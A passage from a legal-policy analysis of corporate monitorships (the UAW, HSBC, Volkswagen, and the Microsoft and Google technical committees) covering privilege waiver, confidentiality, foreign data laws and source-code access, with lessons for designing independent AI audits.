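A company without a Rule 502(d) order may have to rely on selective waiver, the contested idea that it can show privileged material to one outsider and still withhold it from others. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the idea in 1978 in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith*. Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate possible bribes and had given the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company suing Diversified wanted the report. The judges held that Diversified had waived its privilege only towards the commission, partly because they didn't want to discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

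Most other federal appeals courts that have considered the question disagree. The District of Columbia Circuit rejected selective waiver in 1981, and the Third, First, Sixth, Tenth and Ninth Circuits later did too. The Second Circuit has not ruled it out in cases where the agency promised confidentiality.

The Sixth Circuit's 2002 decision matters most for the UAW because that court covers Michigan. The hospital company Columbia/HCA had given the Justice Department internal audits of its Medicare billing under a confidentiality agreement. Private parties suing over the billing asked for the audits and got them. Without its 2021 order, the UAW would have had good reason to worry that a promise of secrecy from Barofsky wouldn't protect it either.

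Courts that reject selective waiver usually reason that the privilege exists so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers, and that a client who willingly shows the advice to a regulator doesn't seem to need that protection. The judges also dislike letting a company give documents to one opponent for tactical reasons and hide them from another. Judge Danny Boggs, who dissented in the Columbia/HCA case, argued that the government would often never see this material if sharing it meant sharing it with everyone. I think his argument matters more for oversight, but few appeals courts have accepted it. The committee that drafted Rule 502 considered a general protection for disclosures to federal agencies but left it out.

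A company can also lose privilege by showing documents to an auditor. In 1997 the First Circuit held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had lost its privilege over its lawyers' bills by showing them to Defense Department auditors, so the tax authorities could have them too. The risk is usually smaller for work product, because a company loses that protection mainly by showing the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one. Disclosure to privately hired auditors raises similar questions, which courts have also faced in disputes over data breaches.

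#### The exception for banks

Congress granted selective waiver to banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), anyone who gives information to a banking agency during supervision can still claim any privilege over it against everyone else. The statute covers federal, state and foreign bank supervisors and, since 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A bank can therefore show an examiner its lawyers' memo on a lending problem without having to give the memo to customers who sue over the same loans.

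Root's proposed legislation to protect monitors' communications would do something similar for monitorships. An AI version of the bank statute would help a developer that wanted to show a privileged safety review to a government evaluator. It wouldn't help the developer share that review with a private auditor, because section 1828(x) protects only disclosures to public authorities.

### What Barofsky found

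By January 2025 the union had given Barofsky full copies of several hundred documents that it had previously redacted. According to the *Monitor’s Twelfth Status Report* (UAW Monitor, 2025), published that June, some relevant documents arrived only on 9 May, almost five months after the ruling. The union had by then produced about 128,000 documents, but text and WhatsApp messages from about five people were still missing.

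Barofsky published his findings anyway because he thought Mock had waited too long to be cleared. He found nearly all the allegations against her unsupported. He thought she had been wrong to choose her own designs for strike signs, but that this didn't justify taking 11 departments from her. He concluded that Fain had planned the move in advance and had retaliated because she refused to make exceptions to the spending rules for his staff.

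Someone had deleted at least 123 of the missing texts from Fain's phone, all from the periods under investigation, according to an Arizona Daily Star report on Barofsky's December 2025 findings. Fain suggested that he might have deleted them by accident along with spam, or that someone else might have used his phone. Barofsky didn't believe either explanation, and recovered the messages from other officials' phones. He also obtained more than 400 other documents, some of which showed that two of Fain's aides had almost entirely rewritten the compliance report against Mock, adding false allegations and removing information that helped her.

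The union's compliance director and Fain's chief of staff resigned, and the union agreed to give Mock and Boyer their responsibilities back. Barofsky wrote that the messages at issue in court were material to his investigation, so the ruling evidently mattered. It's less clear how much of the messages' value came from privileged material and how much from ordinary messages that the privilege review had delayed.

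Lawson's order also couldn't recover records that someone had already deleted. Barofsky was lucky that the sender and recipient of a text message each have a copy. An AI auditor may find no second copy of missing deployment logs, so a right to see the logs needs to come with a duty to keep them.

### The grand jury and the monitor's critics

The limit on passing documents to the government began to matter in 2026. Barofsky reported in June that Fain had acted improperly to obtain financial benefits for his fiancée, and that Boyer's failure to approve a bonus may have contributed to Fain's retaliation against him. Fain called the allegations false. Citing internal emails, Welch (2026) reported in *DOJ investigating allegations against UAW President Shawn Fain* that a federal grand jury was already investigating and had subpoenaed Barofsky. Barofsky's law firm told the union that he would comply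 but would redact or withhold communications with its lawyers.

The union would have hoped for that when it asked for protection in 2021, though the emails show only what Barofsky intended to do. The rest of what he had collected had no such protection. If a developer lets in an AI auditor, a prosecutor could probably subpoena the auditor's unprivileged files too.

Barofsky's critics object more to how he has used his position than to his access. In December 2023, after the union called for a ceasefire in Gaza, he phoned Fain to object to a statement that he thought compared Israel to the Nazis. In a recording described in *The War on the UAW* (Fanger, 2026), he said the comparison could "potentially cross the line into the area of antisemitism". He told Fain that the call had nothing to do with the monitorship. Two months later he sent the board a letter on the subject from the Anti-Defamation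 League and acknowledged that it was outside his jurisdiction. He opened his investigation of Fain later that month.

Levin and Paul argued in *Why Is the UAW's Federal Monitor Involving Himself in the Union's Stance* that the monitor's comments called into question his ability to keep serving effectively. Cathy Highet, a lawyer who represented members of the Teamsters union during its own monitorship, told Fanger that someone with the power to seek an officer's removal can't make suggestions in a purely personal capacity. She also thought the June 2026 report should not have addressed how aggressively the union should bargain, which is for members to decide in elections. Labor Notes' *On Eve of Election, UAW's Shawn Fain Stands Up to Government Monitor* (2026) reported that Fain's supporters also objected to the timing, because he was running for re-election and ballots were due to go out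 in August. By then the union had paid Barofsky's firm $25.39 million since 2021, according to Snell, Noble and Ramseth of The Detroit News.

The phone call was a serious misjudgement, but the deleted texts and the rewritten compliance report are good evidence whatever Barofsky's motives were. Highet's point about scope seems more useful for designing audits. Barofsky's mandate covers "unethical practices" as well as corruption, and he had nearly all the union's internal messages to read, so he could form a view on almost any quarrel among its leaders. Lawson decided which documents the monitor could see, whereas the judges in Apple's appeal also limited the questions its monitor could pursue. An AI auditor with deep access would need rules about both what it can see and what it can investigate.

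Union members don't seem to have held the reports against Fain. They re-elected him by a huge margin in October 2026, according to *The Militants’ Victory at the UAW* (Meyerson, 2026), which called the monitor "out-of-control".

### The need for a pending case

The *Consent Decree* (2021) lets the court enforce its terms until 12 January 2027, and any party can ask for an extension on or before that date. Until then, a judge can settle further disputes between Barofsky and the union. The union's protection against waiver also depended on having a case before that judge. A developer that hires an AI auditor under an ordinary contract has no pending case, so it has no judge to order it to open its files, or to protect its privilege against other litigants if it does.

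## HSBC, Volkswagen and the limits set by foreign data laws

The UAW's records were in the United States, where Judge Lawson could order the union to produce them. Some of a multinational company's records are subject to foreign laws, and a US monitor may need foreign officials' permission to read them. Officials gave the monitor at London-based HSBC that permission on the understanding that his work would stay secret. Journalists and members of the public have been trying to see one of his reports since 2015.

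### The promise behind the monitor's access

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that poor controls at its US bank had let drug traffickers launder about $881 million, and that the group had processed payments for parties under US sanctions. It forfeited $1.256 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement that required a monitor. Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, became the monitor. He also did similar work for the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had brought their own cases against the bank.

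HSBC promised Cherkasky the same broad access to records and employees that SQM later promised its monitor, but it couldn't waive other countries' secrecy laws. To judge whether HSBC's staff in Malaysia were checking where customers' money came from, for instance, Cherkasky needed the Malaysian regulator's approval to look at confidential customer information. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), he and HSBC expressly assured foreign regulators that the information would stay confidential. Without those assurances, he couldn't have seen much of it.

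In January 2015 Cherkasky delivered a report of more than 1,000 pages, including separate reviews of HSBC's operations in six countries. The Justice Department summarized it in a six-page public filing. According to the filing, HSBC was making progress, but too slowly on corporate culture and compliance technology. Some senior managers had pushed back against the findings of internal reviewers, and one final audit report was more favorable to the business as a result. HSBC's leaders then sought to reassign the people responsible and cut their bonuses.

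John Gleeson, the federal judge in Brooklyn who had approved the agreement, ordered the department to file the full report with the court so that he could read it. The department asked him to keep it sealed and attached letters from several regulators, which Global Investigations Review describes. The FCA warned that if the report came out, other countries might refuse to let Cherkasky assess HSBC's operations for the rest of the agreement. Malaysia's regulator pointed out that it had let him see information about HSBC's Malaysian customers because of the promise of confidentiality. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority thought whistleblowers and staff might speak to him less candidly.

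These letters came from interested parties, but the threat was credible because Cherkasky had years of work left and any regulator that felt misled could stop approving his visits.

### The argument for publication

Hubert Dean Moore had filed a complaint against HSBC with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In November 2015 he wrote to the court that the monitor's report might help him, and Judge Gleeson treated his letter as a request to unseal the report.

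The public has a right to see many *judicial documents*, meaning documents that are relevant to a judge's work. In *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.*, Gleeson (2016) decided that the monitor's report was a judicial document because the criminal case was still open in his court and he expected to need the report when prosecutors asked him to dismiss the charges. He also reasoned that a deferred prosecution agreement takes the place of a guilty plea or a trial, both of which the public can normally watch. He thought critics who had called the deal too lenient should be able to find out whether it was working and whether he was overseeing it properly.

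Gleeson accepted that publication could damage Cherkasky's relations with foreign regulators, but thought redactions could prevent this. He would keep five of the six country reviews sealed. From the rest, he would remove the names of countries, anything foreign authorities identified as confidential, employees' identities, and details that criminals could exploit. Cherkasky had told the court that the report could be redacted without harming his work, although it would lose important context. Gleeson even found support in the Hong Kong letter, which described the report as largely historical because HSBC had fixed, or was fixing, many of the problems.

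In *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), the Second Circuit overturned Gleeson's order. The judges reasoned that he had no authority to supervise the agreement, so the report wasn't relevant to his work and the public had no right to it as a judicial document. They didn't decide whether his redactions would have been enough.

Dennis Kelleher, who ran the campaign group Better Markets, told Fortune (2017) that the court had put private interests above the public interest. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who had filed a brief in support of access, had written in 100Reporters' *HSBC Judge* (2016) that in some of these agreements the public doesn't even know who the monitor is, and that when a prosecution quietly ends, the public has no idea whether the company complied. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed that the law required the reversal but urged Congress to change it. According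 to the lawyers Bruce and Marinzel, she objected that prosecutors alone decide whether a company has kept its promises, and so act as "prosecutor, jury, and judge".

Garrett and Pooler were right that outsiders have little information to judge by. If a monitor reports that a bank has barely changed and prosecutors drop the charges anyway, outsiders may not find out.

The result would probably have been different under a consent decree. The Second Circuit contrasted HSBC's case with an earlier one about two jails in Erie County, New York. A judge had a role in enforcing that settlement, so the public could see the compliance reports. A monitor who can turn to a judge is more likely to get documents but has a weaker claim to keep its reports secret. An AI developer may dislike court supervision for both reasons.

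### The HSBC report under freedom-of-information law

The Second Circuit had suggested requesting the report under the Freedom of Information Act instead, which lets the public ask federal agencies for their records. Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed journalist, did so in 2019. The Justice Department refused, mainly under an exemption for reports prepared for bank regulators, and Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal court in Washington let the department withhold the entire report.

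In March 2024 an appeals court sent the case back. Since 2016 an agency withholding a record has had to show that releasing it would foreseeably cause harm, even if an exemption covers it. In *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice*, Rogers (2024) wrote for the court that the department hadn't shown this for every part of the report. Its sworn statements were vague and didn't address Gleeson's redactions.

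Contreras then read the redacted version himself, and in January 2026 he again ruled that the department could withhold all of it. He was sceptical of most of the department's reasons. He thought a few more redactions would deal with the risk that criminals might learn something useful, and that the department hadn't explained why criticism from 2015 would still undermine confidence in the bank. He also doubted that banks would become far less cooperative, since HSBC had promised full cooperation under threat of prosecution. But he accepted that employees would be more guarded if their statements might become public. In his view, that justified withholding the monitor's criticisms of HSBC, at least where they drew on what employees had told the monitor, but not the "mundane" passages on how the monitor had done his work.

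Only the foreign regulators' concerns gave Judge Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia a reason to withhold every page. An FCA official swore that the regulator had expected the entire report to stay secret and believed publishing it would be a crime under British law. The official added that the FCA might refuse to share such information with overseas authorities if outsiders could obtain it through foreign courts. Contreras concluded that releasing even a harmless page would show foreign regulators that they couldn't rely on American promises of secrecy.

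This reasoning implies that no redaction could be enough, because the release itself causes the harm, whatever the page contains. That seems too strong, since the only sworn evidence from abroad came from an official at one regulator, who had said only that the regulator might refuse to cooperate. But someone in Cherkasky's position would have good reason to worry about even a small chance of losing access to a whole country's records.

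Leopold and BuzzFeed also pointed out that the department had published summaries of the monitor's findings for years. Contreras didn't think those summaries broke the promise, because they didn't contain the report's own text. AI auditors could use the same distinction by agreeing with the developer at the start that the full report will stay private and that the auditor will publish a summary. Anyone who shares information on those terms would have no reason to feel deceived later. The auditor should write the summary, because the prosecutors who wrote the HSBC summaries had their own settlement to defend.

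The case is on appeal again. In July 2026 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to keep the report secret (*U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, 2026). They argued that foreign supervisors would otherwise share less information, share it later or stop sharing it. The court had not yet set a date for argument.

### Siemens, Ocwen and the limits of a promise

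Companies outside banking have less protection against disclosure of their monitors' records. The German engineering company Siemens had a monitor, Theo Waigel, for four years under a 2008 plea agreement over foreign bribery. In 2013 the journalism organisation 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for his work plans, reports and related records, and sued the following year. The department released about 500 pages and withheld about 4,300.

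Contreras, who also heard this case, looked at a sample of the withheld records and ruled in June 2018 that the department had often withheld too much. Inside Government Contracts lists material he thought it couldn't withhold, including Waigel's final work plans, parts of the exhibits to his annual reports, and sections of those reports on industry best practice. The department had to review its redactions. It couldn't use the exemption for bank regulators' reports, which had decided the HSBC case.

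The Siemens ruling gave the side seeking public access useful information about the monitor's work plan, with fairly little harm. A work plan shows what a monitor set out to check, so readers can use it to judge whether the review was serious. An AI auditor could likewise publish its test plan after the audit, leaving out anything that would help people misuse the model.

A monitor's report can also reach people who are suing the company. Ocwen, a mortgage servicing company, had a monitor under an order from New York's financial regulator. New York law protects the regulator's examination reports, and papers arising from them, from subpoena. A whistleblower who was suing Ocwen in Texas on the federal government's behalf demanded the monitor's reports. In 2015 the federal court there weighed the case for confidentiality against the reports' value to the lawsuit, declined to apply the New York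 rule, and ordered Ocwen to produce them. A state statute therefore couldn't guarantee secrecy in a federal court in another state, and a promise in a contract would presumably offer less protection.

Courts have sometimes given more protection to material that exists only because of a settlement. In 1998 the Second Circuit kept private litigants from getting recordings of stock traders' phone calls, because a consent decree had required the traders' firms to make the recordings and provided that they would stay confidential. When the restaurant chain Denny's made a similar argument, a court protected the training materials and policies that its decree required, but ordered it to produce similar documents from before the decree. By that logic, a developer would have a better claim to protect an auditor's new test results than its own existing logs.

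A judge can also protect a monitor's materials in advance. In 2005, a court protected everything that the independent examiner of the software company Computer Associates collected or wrote, and shielded the examiner from having to testify. Prosecutors, the company and the examiner had all asked for this protection.

### Volkswagen's public reports and private files

Volkswagen's settlements called for both public and confidential reports. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in Detroit to charges over software that cheated US diesel emissions tests. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, became its monitor for three years and reported confidentially to prosecutors. He was also the compliance auditor under a separate civil consent decree in California, which required annual public reports. It was clear from the start which reports would be published, so Thompson didn't have to make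 the kind of promise that caused so much trouble at HSBC.

He still had difficulty getting information. Volkswagen withheld or redacted some material, relying on privilege and on German and European Union data-protection law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, about a year into the monitorship, covers any information about an identifiable person. An engineer's email about an emissions test is therefore the engineer's personal data as well as a company record. To send it to the United States, a company needs a legal basis for using the data and another for the transfer. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or agency isn't enough by itself unless it rests on an international agreement such as a treaty. The company may still have another ground, such as needing the transfer to defend a legal claim, but it has to show that the ground applies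 to the particular data. Because fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, a cautious lawyer will black out names that a monitor would like to see.

Volkswagen also had reason to worry about who else might get its files. In March 2017 prosecutors in Munich searched the offices of Jones Day, the American law firm that had run its internal investigation. Volkswagen asked Germany's Constitutional Court to stop them from using the seized material, and lost in 2018. Many of those papers would have been privileged in the United States, but that gave them little protection in Germany.

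Thompson certified Volkswagen's compliance programme in September 2020, so the missing material evidently didn't stop him reaching a conclusion. He was mainly assessing whether the company's current controls worked, and he could often do that without knowing which employee had written an email. The missing names would have been a much bigger problem for a monitor trying to establish who took part in a fraud.

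### The French blocking statute

A *blocking statute* protects a state's control over what information leaves the country, whereas data-protection law is meant to protect people. France's dates from 1968, and the French parliament strengthened it in 1980, partly in response to American lawsuits that demanded documents from French companies. It bars people in France from giving foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm the country's sovereignty or essential economic interests. It also bars anyone from seeking or sending such information as evidence for foreign legal proceedings, unless they go through a treaty or another lawful channel. Offenders risk up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

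French courts have rarely punished anyone under the statute, and in 1987 the US Supreme Court held that it doesn't stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence. A French company with an American monitor was still in an awkward position, because the monitor's job was to collect information about the company and report on it to US prosecutors.

The Justice Department found a way around this in its bribery settlements with the engineering company Technip and the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent, both in 2010, and with Total in 2013. Each company had a French monitor who sent reports to a French authority, which could check that nothing in them broke the blocking statute before passing them on to the Americans.

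This arrangement let prosecutors get their reports lawfully, and the companies didn't have to choose which country's law to break. But it also let a French official read the reports before the prosecutors did and withhold parts of them. That would matter more if a report criticized a company the French government considered strategically important than it might for a review of accounting procedures.

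France later took on more of the monitoring itself. A 2016 law created a national anti-corruption agency that can supervise companies' compliance programmes. When the aircraft maker Airbus settled bribery cases with France, Britain and the United States in 2020, the French agency monitored the company and the Justice Department did not appoint its own monitor. Since 2022, companies that receive foreign requests for sensitive information have had to notify a French government office, which advises them on whether the statute applies.

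The statute targets foreign authorities and proceedings, so it probably wouldn't stop a French AI developer from hiring a private American auditor who reported only to the developer. If the auditor also had to report to a US agency, the developer would have the same problem as Total.

### Restrictions in China

China's rules are stricter. Under its Data Security Law of 2021, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval, and a law on personal information passed the same year contains a similar rule. China's broad state secrets law can also cover economic and technological information. A monitor usually reports to a law-enforcement body, though it isn't one itself, so a company would take a risk by handing over Chinese files without asking first. Unlike the regulators in HSBC's case, the Chinese authorities may have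 no interest of their own in whether the monitor succeeds.

### What the workarounds cost

When a foreign law forbids disclosure, agreements like SQM's leave the company and the monitor to find a way around it. Several ways are common, and a monitor may need more than one in the same country.

- Local review means that the monitor reads documents where they are and takes no copies. Bruce and Marinzel recommend in-person review for some confidential material, and Inside Government Contracts notes that documents the government never holds are beyond the reach of freedom-of-information requests. The monitor has to pay for travel and often for interpreters, and can't easily compare the files with records in another country. If the company later disputes a finding, the monitor may have only notes to rely on. Local review may also not be enough if the law restricts the information and not just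 the paper, because the monitor's report will carry some of that information abroad.

- With redaction, the monitor gets a copy with the protected details removed. This is slow, and the company's own lawyers usually decide what to remove. A monitor who can't see under the black ink needs some way to check their choices, such as an independent lawyer who compares a sample with the originals.

- Pseudonyms preserve more of a document's value. If "Employee 14" requested a payment and "Employee 14" also approved it, the monitor can see that a control failed without knowing who the person is. This works only if the company uses the same code for the same person in every record. The monitor still can't interview Employee 14, or find out whether a vendor is a relative, until someone supplies the name. The company also usually keeps the key that links codes to names, so European law may still treat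 the records as personal data.

- Consent can remove the legal obstacle for a single person's data, but it is impractical for thousands of customers. People can refuse or change their minds, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. A bank that asked a suspected money launderer for permission to share a file would also be giving a warning. European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer is the one asking.

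- A local monitor knows the language and the law and can keep the working papers in the country. But there are fewer candidates to choose from, and prosecutors may know less about them. The final report still has to cross the border, which is why the French settlements needed a state body too.

- Routing reports through a state body gives the company the best legal protection. The monitor has to accept delay and the possibility that an official will remove something. Prosecutors may not be able to tell whether a short report means that the monitor found little or that the official cut a lot.

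Having to review data in the country where it is held should hinder an AI auditor less than a corporate monitor, because much of what the auditor wants can be computed on the developer's servers there. If an auditor wanted to know how often a model helped users in Germany with requests it should have refused, the developer could run the auditor's program on the German deployment logs and export only the counts. The auditor would still want to read some of the conversations to check the program's classifications. Users put private details into their messages, so replacing their names with codes wouldn't make the conversations anonymous. Someone would have to read them in Germany or remove the private details before exporting them.

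## Technical committees with access to source code at Microsoft and Google

The monitors discussed so far worked mainly from documents and interviews. In antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google, enforcers also needed to know what the companies' software did, so they got the right to send in outside engineers.

### Microsoft's Technical Committee

In 1998 the Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Microsoft settled with the department and nine of the states, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the settlement as a consent decree, its *Final Judgment* (2002). The decree required Microsoft to let computer makers install and promote rival programs. It also required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows PCs exchange information with Microsoft's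 servers, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows.

The decree set up a Technical Committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and they could not work for either for two years after serving. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it a permanent office on the company's Redmond campus.

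On reasonable notice, the committee could interview any Microsoft employee, copy any document, and use any system or enter any building open to Microsoft's staff. It also had access to Microsoft's source code and could "study, interrogate and interact with" it.

The decree barred Windows from prompting users to change the icons a computer maker had chosen until 14 days after they first started the PC. An outsider with only black-box access could test this by setting up a PC and waiting, but would learn only what happened on that PC. An engineer with the source code could find the instructions that triggered the prompt and check what else might trigger it.

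#### Trade secrets and evidence

The source code was among Microsoft's most valuable trade secrets. Committee members and their staff had to accept Microsoft's standard confidentiality agreement for source code, but the plaintiffs had to approve the agreement's terms, so Microsoft couldn't impose terms that made inspection impractical. Whatever the committee collected or wrote was "Highly Confidential" and could normally go only to Microsoft, the plaintiffs and the court. Members couldn't make public statements about their work.

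These terms restricted what the committee could do with the code after seeing it, much as Judge Lawson's order later restricted the use of the UAW's privileged emails. Similar terms seem a good way to handle AI developers' trade secrets too, since an auditor can't check code or weights that the developer withholds.

The decree also barred the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings, recommendations or work product as evidence in any enforcement proceeding, and barred committee members from testifying. If the committee found a violation, the plaintiffs would have to prove it using their own right to inspect source code and records and to interview staff, subject to privilege. The ban probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to the committee. But if a dispute reached the judge, she couldn't hear from the independent experts who knew the code best.

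#### What the committee did

The plaintiffs' first candidate was Harry Saal and Microsoft's was Franklin Fite, according to the court papers listed on Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* page. Other companies could complain to the committee, anonymously if necessary. The committee would investigate, meet Microsoft's compliance officer at least once to hear the company's side, and propose a remedy if it thought the complaint was justified, but it could not order one. It reported to the plaintiffs every six months and had to tell them immediately if it suspected a violation.

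Much of the committee's work concerned the manuals for the communications protocols. A company that licensed a protocol needed a manual complete enough to build a working product from. That is hard to judge by reading, so the committee's engineers wrote prototype programs from the manuals and tested them. When a prototype failed, they looked for what the manual had left out and reported the gap to Microsoft. The manuals were so poor that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite them and to extend the part of the decree that covered them. The decree was meant to last five years but did not fully expire until May 2011.

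An AI auditor could use this method by trying to rebuild a safety test from the developer's published description and checking whether it gives the same result.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) calls the Microsoft committee a success, largely because of the committee's on-site office, its access to staff and source code, and its authority to test products. It also credits the committee with turning the decree's broad language into measurable benchmarks. That seems a fair judgement of how well the committee checked compliance, but it doesn't show whether the decree restored competition. Netscape, the browser whose decline had prompted much of the case, fell from over 90% of the market in the mid-1990s to under 1% by the end of 2006, according to an estimate in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends* (2011). Enforcers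 could use the committee's access to check whether Microsoft was following the decree, but that access couldn't make up for weak rules.

#### The states that didn't settle

Microsoft had consented to the committee. Nine other states and the District of Columbia rejected the settlement and asked Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly for tougher terms, including a special master to oversee Microsoft. She refused to appoint one and, eWeek reported, told the states to form their own enforcement committee with access to Microsoft's source code and accounts. These states got their access through a ruling after a hearing, without Microsoft's agreement.

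She had reason to be careful about a special master. In 1997 the judge in an earlier Microsoft case had appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig to sort out a dispute over whether the company was violating a previous decree. An appeals court removed Lessig the next year, holding that a judge can use outsiders to help supervise a remedy but can't, over a party's objection, let them decide the central question of what a decree requires.

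### The European Commission's monitoring trustee

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, tried to place a similar inspector at Microsoft without a settlement or a court order. In March 2004 it ruled that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, and ordered the company to give rivals the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows and to sell a version of Windows without its media player.

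The decision also called for a monitoring trustee. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission would appoint the trustee from a list of candidates drawn up by Microsoft. The trustee would give opinions, on request or on its own initiative, on whether Microsoft was complying, and would have access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code. Microsoft would pay all the costs.

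The computer scientist Neil Barrett became the trustee in 2005. Like the American committee, he couldn't make public statements about his work. Out-Law reported that a non-confidential version of his final report would go into the case file, where Microsoft could see it, while his other communications with the Commission would be treated as its internal documents. He found Microsoft's technical documentation badly inadequate. Relying partly on his work, the Commission fined the company €280.5 million in July 2006 for failing to comply.

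Microsoft had meanwhile challenged the 2004 decision. In 2007, the Court of First Instance upheld most of it but annulled the trustee's powers (case T-201/04).

The first problem was that the Commission couldn't delegate its power under EU law to investigate companies to an independent third party. It could hire an expert to advise it while it used that power itself. But the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Court of First Instance* explains that the trustee could have demanded access independently of the Commission, with no time limit, and would have done much more than report on what Microsoft did.

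The second reason was money. Monitoring compliance was the Commission's own job, and no EU law let it charge Microsoft for the cost.

Companies could still agree to trustees after the ruling, and they often do when they offer commitments to get a merger approved. In 2009, the Commission gave up Microsoft's full-time trustee and decided to consult technical experts as needed.

Microsoft had to open its source code to a committee in Washington but not to a trustee in Brussels, even though the two would have had much the same powers. Microsoft had consented to the committee and a court had ordered it, while the trustee's role was based only on an agency's decision. A regulator that wants private auditors to inspect an AI model would be wise to get a statute that authorizes the inspection and specifies who pays. Otherwise the developer may be able to have even a useful audit struck down.

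### Google's Technical Committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. His *Final Judgment* (2025), which he entered on 5 December after a second trial about remedies, requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results while they develop their own products.

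A five-member Technical Committee, which Google pays for, helps enforce these requirements. Its members are experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data privacy. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three choose the other two.

The access clause is nearly the same as Microsoft's, except that it covers Google's "source code and algorithms". It doesn't mention model weights, which aren't part of a model's source code, even though Google's search engine relies partly on trained models. The committee can probably still access the weights, since it may use "any system or equipment to which Google personnel have access". But an AI auditor's contract should name the weights, so that the auditor doesn't have to argue that a broader clause covers them.

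#### Google's objections

In a brief that September, Google (2025) had objected that the plaintiffs' draft let the plaintiffs and the committee decide what the judgment required, such as which competitors qualified for data and how to protect users' privacy. Google argued that only a judge could make those decisions under Article III of the US Constitution, and that making them without hearing Google would deny it due process.

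Google also objected that the committee could demand documents, interviews and access to buildings without stated limits, and that Google would have no way to challenge an unreasonable request. When Google asked the plaintiffs why the committee needed source code, they couldn't give a specific reason, according to Google, and said only that some of the committee's technical duties might involve Google's algorithms.

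Google's draft would have given the committee much less access. The committee could have made "reasonable and proportional requests" for interviews and non-privileged documents. It could have used Google's systems only to test the safeguards for user data, and it would have had no right to source code. If Google and the committee disagreed about the scope of a request, either side could have asked the judge to decide.

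Mehta mostly adopted the plaintiffs' wording on access. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he noted that the Microsoft committee had many of the same broad functions. But he gave Google the right to be heard in court on any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. He was "skeptical" of both sides' promise to bring him only their most important disputes.

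The plaintiffs can fairly be criticized for not explaining why they needed the code, but that's a weak reason to leave it out. The committee has to investigate complaints from competitors, and neither the plaintiffs nor Google could know in advance which complaints would depend on how the software worked. Limiting access to reasonable requests would have been easier to defend. The judgment provides for "reasonable access" to systems and buildings, but it puts no such limit on source code and omits Google's procedure for disputes about requests. Google could presumably still go to the judge, who kept general authority over the judgment.

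The committee's access to privileged documents could be disputed later. The plaintiffs' right to inspect Google's records is subject to "legally recognized privileges", but the committee may copy "any document", and Mehta didn't adopt Google's proposed word "non-privileged". A court might not read that omission as removing Google's privilege, given how long Lawson took to work out what the UAW had agreed to.

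Unlike Microsoft, Google never consented to its committee. Apple had argued that a monitor's powers depended on whether the company had consented, but Google's case suggests that a US court that has found a violation can appoint outsiders to inspect a company's code without its consent. The committee can inspect and advise, but the judge makes the final decision about what Google has to do.

#### Confidentiality, testimony and future jobs

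The committee's members and staff have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the one for source code needs the plaintiffs' approval. The judgment doesn't require Google's standard form as a starting point. It also sets separate limits on what competitors may have. Under its section on sharing user data, Google needn't disclose trade secrets such as algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. An AI auditor could similarly examine a developer's model closely without the public or other developers learning how it works.

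The judge may accept the committee's reports as evidence when a plaintiff tries to enforce the judgment, but no other court may have them for any other matter. This is better than the rule in Microsoft's decree because the enforcers can use the committee's findings, and Google has less reason to worry about helping everyone else who is suing it. Members still can't be made to testify. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed giving the committee's staff the same protection, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

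Under the same filing, the experts can't work for Google or for a competitor in search, search advertising or generative AI for a year after leaving the committee, unless the court approves. The parties proposed a list of 11 companies to count as competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The restriction protects Google's secrets, but it rules out the companies most likely to hire an AI expert. AI auditors with access to model internals will face the same difficulty, and may have to pay their staff enough to make up for it.

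The committee also needs confidential information from Google's competitors. Google wanted to see everything from third parties that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (May 2026) gave Google only the material the committee had relied on for the important parts of a recommendation, with a right to ask for more. Mehta worried that companies would otherwise tell the committee less. Colorado's group wanted to keep competitors' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless the judge had reviewed them first. Mehta didn't require that review, but Google has to believe in good faith that it needs to see a plan to decide whether to object.

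Google has won some of these arguments. In *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, May (2026) reported that Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee. Mehta also predicted that future disputes could be resolved "very quickly".

#### The appeals

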